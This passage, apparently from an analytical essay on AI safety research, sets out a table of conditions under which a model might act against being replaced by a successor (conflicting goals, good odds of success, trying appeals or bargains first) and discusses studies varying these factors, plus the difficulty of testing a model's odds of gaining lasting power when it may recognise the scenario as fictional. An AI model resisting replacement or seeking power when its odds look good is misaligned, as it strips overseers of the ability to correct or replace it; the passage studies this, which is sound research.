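| The successor's goals | It acts more often if the successor's goals conflict with its own |
| Chance of success | It acts when its odds are good and waits or gives in when they are poor |
| Milder remedies | It tries an appeal or a bargain first if that seems likely to work |

Existing studies partly make some of these comparisons. Lynch and colleagues varied the successor's goals, and Gomez added a milder remedy. None of the experiments described here varied the model's odds of gaining lasting power, the comparison that matters most for Copeland's claim about dominance.

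That comparison would be difficult even in a well-designed test. A model that could judge its odds accurately might also realise that the power on offer was fictional, and behave well because it had nothing to gain. If it believed the power was real, its behaviour would be evidence about its motives but not about whether it could succeed. Researchers can't safely remove this uncertainty by offering the model real power.
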